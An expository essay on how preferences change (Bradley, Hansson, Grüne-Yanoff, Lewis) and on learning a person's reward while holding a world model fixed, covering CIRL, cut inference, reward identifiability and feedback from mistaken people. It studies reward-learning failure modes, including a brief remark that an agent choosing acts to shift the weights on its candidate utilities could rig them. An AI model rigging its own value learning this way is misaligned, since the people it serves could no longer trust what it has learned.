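This is the correct way to revise her attitudes if she is certain of A and her conditional desirabilities given A have not changed. Bradley calls the second requirement rigidity and proves that it also keeps her conditional probabilities given A the same. Rigidity can fail when the way she learns A also affects her attitudes. Bradley's examples are learning about a poisonous snake by standing on it and learning about the effects of alcohol by drinking it. Similarly, someone who learns that a fish is bad by getting sick from it may stop liking fish altogether, which is more than the information warrants.

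**Jeffrey conditioning.** Now suppose that she has seen no report but has come to distrust the inspectors, and her probability of mercury rises from 0.1 to 0.4. She is not certain of anything new, so she has no proposition to condition on. Jeffrey's rule applies to a partition, which is a set of possibilities A₁, A₂, … of which exactly one is true. Here they are mercury and no mercury. Her probabilities for these change, while her probabilities for everything else given each of them stay the same:

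Q(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

The familiar use of the rule, as Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, notes, is for things half seen or half remembered. If only beliefs have changed, the new desirabilities are

W(X) = Σ V(X and Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σ V(Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

The number k measures how much better or worse the world now looks than it did, and subtracting it keeps V(T) at zero. In the example, k is 0.4 × (−4.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.5. The value of fish is then 0.4 × (−8.5) + 0.6 × 1.5 − (−1.5) = −1, and the value of lentils is 1.

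Strictly, when she comes to distrust inspectors, she changes her conditional probability that the fish contains mercury given that it has passed inspection. If she already knows that this fish has passed, the calculation above is all she needs. Otherwise she can use what Bradley calls Adams conditioning, which changes the conditional probability without changing the probability that the fish passed. In an example from Bradley's own experience, someone told him that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This raised his probability of an attack given young in the nest but gave him no reason to think young more or less likely. It is hard to name a fact he learned for certain that would produce this change by classical conditioning. Even some changes of belief therefore don't fit a model in which only information changes.

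Rigidity isn't guaranteed here either. If Bradley hears that someone is going to take the bus, he may infer that she knows the bus is reliable, and lower his probability that she will be late if she takes it. This change in a conditional belief is rational, so he regards the formulas as aids to judgement rather than rules of inference.

**Generalised conditioning.** Finally, suppose that she comes to care about fish. Her probability of mercury is still 0.1, but the desirability of eating fish falls to −1 and that of lentils rises to 1. The general formula is

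W(X) = Σ [V(X and Aᵢ) + W(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × Q(Aᵢ | X)

The partition is now fish and lentils. When no probability changes, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows, the formula reduces to

W(X) = V(X) + Σ [W(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ | X)

Fish has become less desirable to her by 1.5, and lentils more desirable by 1.5. If she would eat fish with probability 0.8 at a harbour restaurant, and lentils otherwise, the desirability of going there changes by 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.9.

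The next table shows how much more she likes fish than lentils, first overall and then on each supposition about the mercury.

| | Overall | Supposing mercury | Supposing no mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | −8 | 2 |
| Learns of the mercury | −8 | −8 | (ruled out) |
| Distrusts the inspectors | −2 | −8 | 2 |
| Cares about fish | −2 | −11 | −1 |

She would stop eating fish whether she distrusted the inspectors or cared about fish. If a laboratory she trusts then declared the fish free of mercury, she would go back to eating it if she had stopped out of distrust, but not if she had stopped out of concern for fish.

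A change of preference is therefore wholly due to belief if, for some partition, the conditional desirabilities given each member stay the same and so do the differences in desirability between members. The first condition, rigidity, is too weak on its own. The woman who cares about fish satisfies it for the partition of fish and lentils because, supposing that she eats fish, she would be exactly as glad as before to find it clean. But the difference in desirability between fish and lentils has changed. Grüne-Yanoff reports that Bradley takes any revision to count as generalised conditioning on some partition, so the general formula by itself excludes nothing.

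Stigler and Becker could reply that she may always have thought it 4 units worse to eat a creature that suffers, and that her probability that fish suffer has risen from 0.1 to 0.85. That would lower the value of eating fish by 3 units with or without mercury, giving the same numbers in the bottom row. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know what she preferred on the supposition that fish suffer, both before and after the change. If that conditional preference stayed the same, her beliefs changed. If it differed, a defender of fixed tastes can always look for another belief, but the thesis explains something only if the defender can identify that belief and show that she already had the matching conditional preference.

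Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, think that some changes are fundamental and do not come from new information about what a person already wants. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2009) allows for such changes by treating options as points in a space of properties, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. On that view, the woman may have always known that fish suffer but only now begun to care. This seems a natural description of many moral conversions, and the models that hold basic desires fixed cannot represent it.

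### Revising a ranking directly

Another tradition does not use probabilities or desirabilities. It comes from the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. Hansson (2026) explains in *Logic of Belief Revision* that its main operations add a sentence to the set or remove one. Either operation may force other changes. Suppose someone believes that inspectors have checked all the fish in the market and that this fish comes from the market. If she learns that nobody has checked this fish, she has to give up one of her two earlier beliefs. The AGM postulates require her to accept the new sentence, remain consistent, and keep as many of her old beliefs as she can, but they do not determine which of the two she gives up.

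Sven Ove Hansson applied the same idea to preferences in the 1990s. In his model, the sentences are comparisons, such as "A is at least as good as B". When a person acquires a new comparison, her revised ranking must include it, be consistent, and differ as little as possible from the old one.

Grüne-Yanoff illustrates the model with someone who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese to the Afghan. She can restore consistency in three ways:

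- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

The last ranking reverses all three of her original comparisons, and the others reverse two each. Hansson's model rules out the last ranking and allows either of the others.

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) breaks the tie by ranking the comparisons themselves. If she is more attached to her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi than to her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, she keeps the first, and her new order is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If she is equally attached to both, she keeps only the new comparison. Haret and Wallner prove that anyone who revises in line with their postulates does so as if following such a ranking.

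Haret and Wallner deliberately set aside where the new comparison came from. This makes their model more general, but it also means that a woman who distrusts inspectors and a woman who cares about fish look alike, because both have acquired the comparison "lentils over fish". Either woman could use a theory of this kind to make her ranking consistent, but it wouldn't show an observer whether her beliefs or her utilities had changed.

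### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms of the Bayesian model

Grüne-Yanoff thinks Hansson's model sometimes gives better advice than Bradley's. He compares them only on preference changes that involve no change in belief, and concedes that this restriction largely disadvantages Bradley's Bayesian model.

He finds the Bayesian model unrealistic because it begins by assigning new desirabilities to every member of a partition. His favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu, and a change of mind usually starts with two of them. This is a fair point about many changes, but in the fish example the woman's attitude to fish as such changed first, and her preference for lentils followed from it.

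He also objects, correctly, that the model leaves out an important mechanism, the effect of one reversed comparison on the rest of the ranking. For a member of its own partition, the formula for pure preference change reduces to W(B) = W(B). It therefore takes as given the new desirabilities of the three restaurants, which are what the diner wanted to work out. Hansson's model includes this mechanism but contains no probabilities, so it cannot be used to work out how a new attitude to fish changes the appeal of a harbour restaurant. Grüne-Yanoff himself lists the omission of such instrumental effects among its weaknesses.

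A further complaint is that the Bayesian model does not use information the person already has about how similar the new ranking is to the old one and about gaps in her preferences. Similarity matters to Grüne-Yanoff because he accepts a principle of conservatism, that one should not give up a preference without a reason. Changing preferences takes effort, an old preference may preserve reasoning that one has since forgotten, and long-term plans depend on some stability. These points are plausible, but counting reversed comparisons is a poor substitute for knowing why a preference changed. Suppose the woman ranks salmon over tuna over lentils, then comes to prefer lentils to salmon out of concern for fish. Moving lentils to the top and moving salmon to the bottom both reverse two comparisons. Only the first makes sense, since the second leaves her preferring tuna to lentils. The Bayesian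 model produces the first ranking if its input is that fish in general has lost enough value. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that reasons can override conservatism and that Hansson's model does not represent them easily.

He illustrates gaps in preferences by comparing two people who prefer A to B and B to C. One also prefers A to C, and the other has no view about A and C. Both come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The person with no view can simply reverse her two comparisons. The other must also give up either her preference for A over C or her new preference for C over B. A desirability function cannot represent the initial difference between them, because any function that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The same is true of the scores in a Bradley–Terry reward model. How much this matters depends on whether the person without a view has a real gap in her preferences or has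 not yet thought about A and C.

The last criticism is that adding a measure of similarity to the Bayesian model can make its advice misleading. Grüne-Yanoff tries two measures. One counts how many options get a new desirability, and the other adds up the sizes of the changes. With four options ranked A, B, C, D and a new preference for C over A, the count treats dropping A to the bottom as a minimal change, although this reverses three comparisons when reversing two would be enough. The sum of changes makes a similar mistake when A and C swap places. But these are faults of the two measures, since a Bayesian can rank the options by desirability and count reversals just as Hansson does. She might also have good reason not to count reversals, because the count treats reversing a near-tie the same as reversing a strong preference, which is a larger change.

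### How credences follow preferences

So far beliefs have changed first and preferences have followed. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (*Synthese*, published online May 2026) reverses this order and covers how a person should revise her credences after her preferences change. Like Hansson's model, its theory requires minimal change. It also lets her treat some preferences as anchors, which she trusts more than the others and uses as reference points in the revision.

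The main result concerns someone who learns that an event has happened. If her anchors are her earlier conditional preferences and her preferences among constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, then the only admissible revised ranking is the one Bayes' rule would give her. Preferences among constant acts show how she ranks outcomes, so these anchors hold her tastes fixed, much as Bradley's conditions do.

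Other anchors can give a different result. If the woman who learns of the mercury keeps her overall preference for fish over lentils, she has to reverse her preference conditional on mercury, and her new preferences are no longer those that Bayes' rule would produce. The theorem does not prove that she would be wrong to do this, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether conditional or unconditional preferences deserve more trust.

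A companion paper, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026), considers people whose credences are not exact. The woman might say only that the chance of mercury is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. A set of probability functions can represent this belief, and the standard rule updates every function in the set by Bayes' rule. The paper finds that this may force her to give up preferences that a minimal change would let her keep. So even where tastes play no part, following the usual rule for beliefs can conflict with keeping as many preferences as possible.

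### What must stay fixed

Bradley's formulas provide a test for outcomes described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about, such as "fish, no mercury". A change is utility revision if her probabilities stay fixed and some of these outcomes become more or less desirable relative to others. It is belief revision if her probabilities change and the outcomes keep their relative desirabilities. When both change, as they may for someone who learns about bad fish by being sick, the revision is mixed. The overall desirability of an act doesn't show which kind of revision occurred, since the appeal of fish fell by the same amount whether the woman distrusted the inspectors or cared about fish.

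The probabilities of states of the world and of what each act would lead to have to stay fixed, but the agent's probabilities for her own acts can change, and normally will. Once the woman who cares about fish is 90 per cent sure that she will have lentils, lentils have a desirability of 0.2 and fish has −1.8, because learning that she will have a meal she already expects tells her little. The difference between them is still 2. Bradley uses this point to answer a puzzle that Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey, that an act one is certain to perform seems to lose all its desirability, and with it the reason for performing it.

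A record of her choices is not enough to apply the test, which also requires her conditional preferences from before and after the change and a way to determine her probabilities. Bradley makes the latter possible by assuming that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. A system that learns a reward from her dinner choices, and attributes every change in them to the reward, assumes that her probabilities stayed the same. If she has stopped eating fish because she distrusts the inspectors, the system will learn a lower reward for fish and keep steering her away from it even after a laboratory she trusts has cleared the fish.

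## Learning a reward while holding the world model fixed

Whether a woman minds eating fish is a fact, just as the fish's mercury content is. A system that learns her reward function from her choices is therefore revising a belief about her preferences, and its own aim need not change.

### Tastes as an unknown quantity

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot applied this idea to people's knowledge of themselves in *Adaptive Utility* (1975). They supposed that someone may not know how much she will enjoy an outcome until she tries it. Her utility function then contains an unknown parameter, θ. She assigns a probability to each possible value of θ, chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule as she gains experience.

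This gives her a reason to experiment. Suppose a new dish is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, her usual dinner is worth 0, and she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will like the dish. For a single dinner she should avoid it, because its expected utility is −0.2. Over ten dinners she should try it on the first night. If she likes it, she can eat it on the other nine nights, and if she doesn't, she can go back to her usual dinner. The chance of nine more good dinners adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the −0.2 she expects from the first, so her expected total is 3.4.

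Daniel Dewey proposed a similar design for artificial agents in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the history of its interactions with the world. It chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ P(history | act) × Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

where the inner sum runs over the candidates U. Evidence changes the weights on the candidates but not the instruction to maximise the weighted sum. (The agent's acts affect the history and so the weights, which leaves room for rigging.)

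The version best known in AI safety is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself. The paper therefore gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. It defines a game between a human who knows the reward parameter θ and a robot that has only a prior over it. Both receive the reward R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ).

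In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If the human and the robot both understand that one of each means "nearly indifferent", she can make one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The evidence her behaviour gives about θ therefore depends on how she expects the robot to interpret it.

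The robot's ranking of its options changes after it sees what she makes. By the test in the last section, this is belief revision, because an outcome that includes the value of θ, such as "90 paperclips, θ = 0.52", is worth the same to the robot before and after. That description may be contentious for people, but designers can build a robot to work this way. Ordinary RLHF instead trains the language model to score well on one fitted reward, and retraining the model on a different reward changes what it is trained to do.

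The game also includes the transition probabilities, which both players know from the start. The robot's world model, its account of how actions lead to outcomes, is therefore fixed by definition, and the robot learns only about the human.

### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

A well-known argument in philosophy seems to forbid turning desires into beliefs. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel in 1996, David Lewis attacked the view that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. His target says that for every proposition A there is another proposition, "A would be good", such that

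V(A) = P(A would be good)

The 1996 version of the argument starts from the fact that Jeffrey's desirability of A is already an average over the ways A could be true, so becoming certain of A should not change it. If the equation holds both before and after the agent learns A, then the probability that A would be good must be the same whether or not she supposes A, which means that A and "A would be good" must be independent.

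Some ordinary things she might learn would break that independence. Let A be "I have lentils tonight", and suppose that A and "A would be good" are independent, each with probability 0.5. She then learns that at least one of them is true, which leaves three combinations, each with probability 1/3. The probability that lentils would be good is now 2/3, but it is 1/2 given that she has them, so the equation no longer holds.

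Huw Price replied that the desirability of A should equal the probability that A would be good *given A*. In the example, this probability stays at 1/2 throughout, so the problem disappears. John Broome made a related proposal that replaces a simple good or bad with degrees of goodness, so that desirability is expected goodness on the supposition that A is true. Lewis did not think that such versions reduce desire to belief. He thought they amount to saying that everyone must have certain basic desires.

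Other replies challenge individual steps of Lewis's argument. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit suggest that what "good" refers to may change with the believer's state of mind, in which case Lewis compares two different propositions. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reject the premise that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. If a certainty always has desirability zero, as in Bradley's formulas for conditioning, then A's desirability becomes zero once the believer is certain of it. This reply defends less than it may seem to, because Bradley and Stefánsson still find that the simple version with only two levels of goodness fails.

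None of this threatens a learner of someone else's utility. The learner values an act at

V(A) = Σ P(θ | A) × V(A, θ)

where V(A, θ) is the act's expected utility for the person if θ is correct. This is Broome's form, and it is consistent because it is ordinary expected utility with θ included in the description of the outcome. The learner has one standing desire, to do well by the person, and a changing set of beliefs about what that takes. Lewis, who defended the separation of beliefs from desires, could accept every part of it. A designer would run into his argument only by using P(θ) instead of P(θ | A) where the learner's act is itself evidence about θ. Adaptive utility comes closer to Lewis's target, since it concerns a person's own desires, but even there she is assumed to want enjoyment all along and to be finding out what provides it.

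### When reward and world model can be learned separately

So the learner has two sets of beliefs, about what the person values and about how the world works. Let w stand for a world model, O for observations of the world and F for the person's feedback. If the observations depend only on the world, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ, w | O, F) ∝ P(θ, w) × P(O | w) × P(F | θ, w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Two conditions let the learner split this in half. The priors must be independent, so that P(θ, w) = P(θ) × P(w), and the probability of the feedback must not depend on the world model, so that P(F | θ, w) = P(F | θ). Then

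P(θ, w | O, F) ∝ [P(θ) × P(F | θ)] × [P(w) × P(O | w)]

The first bracket contains only the reward and the second only the world. Two separate programs could update them without losing information, and it would be correct not to update the world model on the feedback.

Independent priors are often, but not always, a reasonable approximation. For example, people who hate climbing may have moved to flat neighbourhoods, in which case a map of someone's street is evidence about her tastes.

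The condition on feedback is harder to meet. If people choose actions by thinking ahead, the probability of a choice depends on what they expect each action to lead to, and those expectations are usually related to how the world works. The partial-return model of comparisons assumes there is no such dependence, because it leaves transition probabilities out of the score. If people also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, as they apparently did with the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, their comparisons still depend on those expectations even though the model omits them.

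A choice between two routes shows what can go wrong. Someone takes route A instead of route B. She may dislike the stairs on B, or B may be closed. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, independently of the other. She takes A with probability 0.9 if either is true and 0.5 if neither is. The overall probability of seeing her take A is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the joint posterior is

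| | B closed | B open |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the stairs | 0.28125 | 0.28125 |
| Does not mind them | 0.28125 | 0.15625 |

The probability that she dislikes the stairs and the probability that B is closed have both risen from 0.5 to 0.5625. A learner whose world model has B open uses only the right-hand column, so it puts the probability that she dislikes the stairs at 0.28125 / (0.28125 + 0.15625) = 0.643. This estimate is higher because the learner ignores the possibility that she made her choice because the road was closed.

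The hypotheses are also no longer independent. If the learner later finds out that B was closed, the probability that she dislikes the stairs should go back to 0.5, since a closed road explains her choice completely. A learner that stored 0.643 and discarded the record of her choice cannot make this correction.

Something similar could happen in real navigation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 360-million-parameter route-preference model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. If a map showed a closed road as open, a model of this kind could wrongly infer that the thousands of drivers avoiding the road disliked it.

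But 0.643 is the right answer if the walker knows nothing about the closure, because she then chooses as if B were open and her choice is evidence about the stairs but not about the road. Her choice is evidence about a part of the world only if her beliefs track that part. The learner could also remove the dependence by asking which route she would take if both were open, provided she answers the question as asked.

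### Cut inference

Statisticians face the same decision whenever they build a large model out of smaller ones, which Jacob, Murray and colleagues call modules in *Better together?* (2017). One module uses its own data to estimate a quantity that the next module takes as an input. In a full Bayesian analysis, data from the later module also revise the earlier estimate. Cut inference blocks this feedback. *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) describes the "cut" function in the program OpenBUGS as a valve.

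Here the world model is the earlier module and the reward the later one:

Full: P(w | O, F) × P(θ | w, F)

Cut: P(w | O) × P(θ | w, F)

The full analysis differs only in using feedback to help choose the world model. In Jacob and colleagues' formula, it multiplies the first module's posterior by a feedback term. Here that term is P(F | w), the probability of the feedback under each world model after averaging over rewards. If the term is the same for every world model, cutting it doesn't change the posterior over world models.

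A learner with a single fixed world model replaces P(w | O) with one best guess, which Jacob and colleagues call the two-step approach. This is cruder than a proper cut, which keeps the learner's uncertainty about the world and averages over it. In the route example, the cut leaves the probability of a closure at 0.5, and the probability that she dislikes the stairs becomes 0.5 × 0.643 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.571. The next table extends the example to repeated choices of route A, and the same two facts hold throughout.

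| Probability that she dislikes the stairs | One choice | Five choices | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.667 |
| Cut | 0.571 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| World model fixed at "B is open" | 0.643 | 0.950 | 1 |

After one choice, the three methods differ by less than a tenth. With more data, the learner with the fixed world model becomes certain of a conclusion that has a probability of two in three given the evidence.

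Joint inference does better here because the example assumes that its model of the walker is correct. In practice, the model of the person is often the weakest part. Jacob and colleagues describe a drug-research case with the same structure. Researchers generally understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body, so some fit the better-understood model using only its own data, so that the other model can't affect the fit.

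They also analyse a simple case, borrowed from earlier work, with a few good measurements and many possibly biased ones. In the route example, suppose that 100 sensor readings, each with a standard deviation of one minute, average zero minutes of extra travel time on B. Then 1,000 residents report how many minutes they would spend to avoid B, and their answers average one minute with the same standard deviation. The learner models each answer as the real delay plus a shared distaste for the route, and its prior wrongly puts the distaste close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. With a flat prior on the delay, full inference estimates a delay of 0.48 minutes and a distaste of 0.48. The cut estimates no delay and a distaste of 0.91. If the sensors are right, both of the cut's estimates are much closer to the true values.

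If the sensors were faulty and the residents had noticed a real delay, a learner using the cut would mistake their response to the delay for a distaste. A cut protects the world model from errors in the model of the person, but errors in the world model still affect the learned reward. A cut is justified when the learner has good independent evidence about the world and a seriously wrong model of how people give feedback. It is harder to say how wrong that model has to be. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) proves that the cut estimates the first module more accurately than inference without the cut when the second module is grossly misspecified, but notes that this result has limited use when the misspecification is mild and the two methods give similar answers.

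Jacob and colleagues suggest that the analyst first pick the estimate of w that best predicts further observations of the world, and then, among the methods consistent with that estimate, pick the one that best predicts further feedback. They also warn that a quantity shared by two modules may not mean the same thing in both, which applies directly to reward learning. For example, "closed" in the map means that nobody can get through, but in a model of the walker's choices it means that she believes nobody can.

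*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2022) gives a reason to prefer a cut to other ways of blocking feedback. It shows that the cut distribution is the closest to the full one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all distributions without the feedback. However, the cut distribution can be difficult to compute, and Plummer found that the OpenBUGS algorithm does not converge to a well-defined distribution.

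Reward learners usually take the two-step approach without naming it. Many methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, and economists often estimate them from recorded transitions before fitting rewards to the choices. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) doesn't assume known transitions, but one of its two methods still works in two steps. That method uses the recorded transitions to fix a matrix that converts reward weights into action values, then uses the choices to adjust only the weights. The paper's methods beat most of the competitors tested, including several that had the true transitions. This is encouraging for the two-step approach when the demonstrations contain plenty of good data about the world, but it doesn't test what happens if the demonstrator knows something the data leave out.

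### Rewards that agree until the world changes

Suppose now that the world model is correct and the person knows it too. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. Without it, choices have far too much to explain. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknown numbers, 300 of them transition probabilities, while a complete record of behaviour supplies only 20. (One can also hold the reward fixed and learn the beliefs. They cite a study of professional tennis players that takes winning the game to be worth 1 and losing it 0, and infers what servers believe about where to aim.)

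Even with correct beliefs, behaviour leaves more than one reward possible. The classic case is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the episode ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added rewards cancel along any path because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Over a whole episode, only −Φ(starting state) remains. No action can affect this term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

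Suppose a commuter crosses a bridge to reach her office. Setting out for the bridge earns 0, going from the bridge to the office earns 10, and γ is 0.9, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, the new rewards are 4.5 for setting out and 5 for the second leg, and the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If a ferry straight to the office is worth 6, she takes the bridge under either reward function.

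If the bridge closes, and anyone who sets out for it ends up back at home, the shaped reward still gives the right policy as long as the learner applies it to where she actually arrives. She never reaches the bridge, so she never collects the 4.5, and the ferry is best. But many learners represent reward as a function of state and action alone. Such a learner has averaged the bonus over the old transitions and stored 4.5 as the reward for setting out. With the bridge closed, its best policy is to set out over and over, for a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, and never take the ferry. Rawat and Rust can say that shaped rewards predict different behaviour in a new environment, although Ng's theorem covers all environments, because they average the shaping term over one set of transitions and Ng does not.

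They also give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it, which always fits her behaviour perfectly. In their model, this reward equals the true reward plus the discounted value expected from the next state, minus the value of the current state. The fitted reward therefore includes her beliefs about the future, but one can't detect this from how well it fits her choices.

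Another ambiguity arises when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have an expected value of 1, and so do rewards of 2 and 0. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the first pair still has an expected value of 1, but the second has an expected value of 1.8. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use the term S′-redistribution for moving reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value under fixed transition probabilities. This resembles the rescaling of state-dependent utilities.

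The error after the world changes has no upper limit. If the two rewards are x and 2 − x, their expected value is always 1 at even odds, but it is 0.8x + 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Setting x to 124.75 then makes the action worth 100, and setting it to −125.25 makes it worth −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, some other reward has the same expected values under the first set and arbitrary ones under the second, wherever the two sets differ. A learner that relies on such data could correct its world model perfectly and still act on a meaningless reward.

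The tie arises when the data reflect only expected reward, as a noisily rational person's policy does, but not when people compare stretches of behaviour whose outcomes they can see. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with rewards of 1 and 1 who compared the two outcomes directly would pick each half the time, while one with rewards of 2 and 0 would pick the first 88 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches would determine the reward for every transition that can occur. They would not determine the reward for transitions that cannot occur under the present world model, some of which may become possible later.

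This is a good argument for comparisons over demonstrations, but it depends on noise in people's choices. The learner infers how much better an option is from exactly how often people pick it. If people never made mistakes, the data would contain only a ranking, and the learner couldn't use it to determine whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst.

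Some methods can also learn a more portable reward from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment on a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to walk and then had two of its legs disabled. An imitation method whose reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely. A method with a separate component for the shaping term learned a reward that let the ant find a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works requires a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the state, so the ant experiment is evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that it generally will.

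A learner can also watch the same person in several environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that a learner free to choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover a reward that depends on the state, apart from its zero and its unit. This resembles Drèze's proposal to look at acts that bring different probabilities, although here the learner already knows the probabilities and has to infer only the utilities. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact condition for two environments and a reward that depends on state and action. The two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking their discounted transition matrices has a rank one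 less than twice the number of states.

They also prove that no number of environments is enough if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does. Someone who is happier on sunny days will choose the same route as someone who is not, because neither can change the weather. A system that only plans routes doesn't need to know about this preference, but a system that could influence the weather would, and it couldn't learn the preference from any record of their walks.

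## Feedback from people with mistaken beliefs

Most of the results in the last section assume that the person knows how the world works. But people often want AI systems for tasks they do not fully understand, so their feedback reflects their mistaken beliefs as well as their preferences. A learner that treats this feedback as evidence of preferences alone will infer the wrong ones, so it needs a model of how people's beliefs affect their judgments.

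### Three ways to score a clip

In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example, the person judging the robot's moves may wrongly believe that the grid wraps around from left to right. Suppose the grid is a single row of eight cells, with the robot starting in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 8. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure adds 10. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps right.

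The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each clip, and researchers have proposed three ways to calculate it.

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip. The step left scores −1 and the two steps right score −2, so this model predicts that the person will prefer the step left, whatever they believe. But someone who knows that the row ends would probably pick the clip that brings the robot closer to the treasure.

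Cumulative advantage comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. It compares each action in the clip with the best one available:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward from state s if the robot acts as well as possible, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The clip's score is the sum of its advantages. (Knox and colleagues work with the negative of this sum, which they call regret.)

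Bootstrapped return, which Marklund and Van Roy favour, is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come from the clip's final state:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V can be any estimate, including a badly mistaken one. If she knows that the row ends, she thinks cell 1 is seven steps from the treasure and worth 10 − 7 = 3. If she believes the row wraps around, she thinks cell 1 is one step away and worth 9. She values cell 4 at 6 either way.

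| Score | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks the row ends | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks it wraps | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks the row ends | 2 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks it wraps | 8 | 4 |

Evidence suggests that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. In tests with human preferences, Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), gives an example with two clips of two steps each, where every step has a reward of −1. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the regret model favours one of them, which the paper suggests most readers would also prefer.

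### Where the mistake ends up

The last two models predict the same strength of preference between the two clips in the table. Under both models, the gap between the clips' scores is 2 if she thinks the row ends and 4 if she thinks it wraps. The predictions match because both clips start in the same cell and show nothing that would surprise her. They differ when a clip shows something she did not expect.

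Suppose she thinks the row wraps and sees the robot in cell 1 push left against the wall and stay where it is. Cumulative advantage depends on what she expected the action to do, so the push scores 0, the best possible. A step right from cell 1 scores −2. A learner that assumes this model will recover these advantages and look for a reward that would produce them in the real row, which does not wrap. One such reward is the advantages themselves, 0 for pushing against the wall and −2 for stepping away from it. A robot in cell 2 that maximises this reward walks to the left edge and pushes against the wall forever.

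Bootstrapped return scores the clip using the cell where the robot actually ends up. The push scores −1 + 9 = 8 and the step right scores −1 + 8 = 7. She still prefers the push, but the learner can fit this preference with a reward of −1 for each action and a high value for cell 1. Her mistake is then contained in V. The learner discards V, keeps the reward, and plans with its own map.

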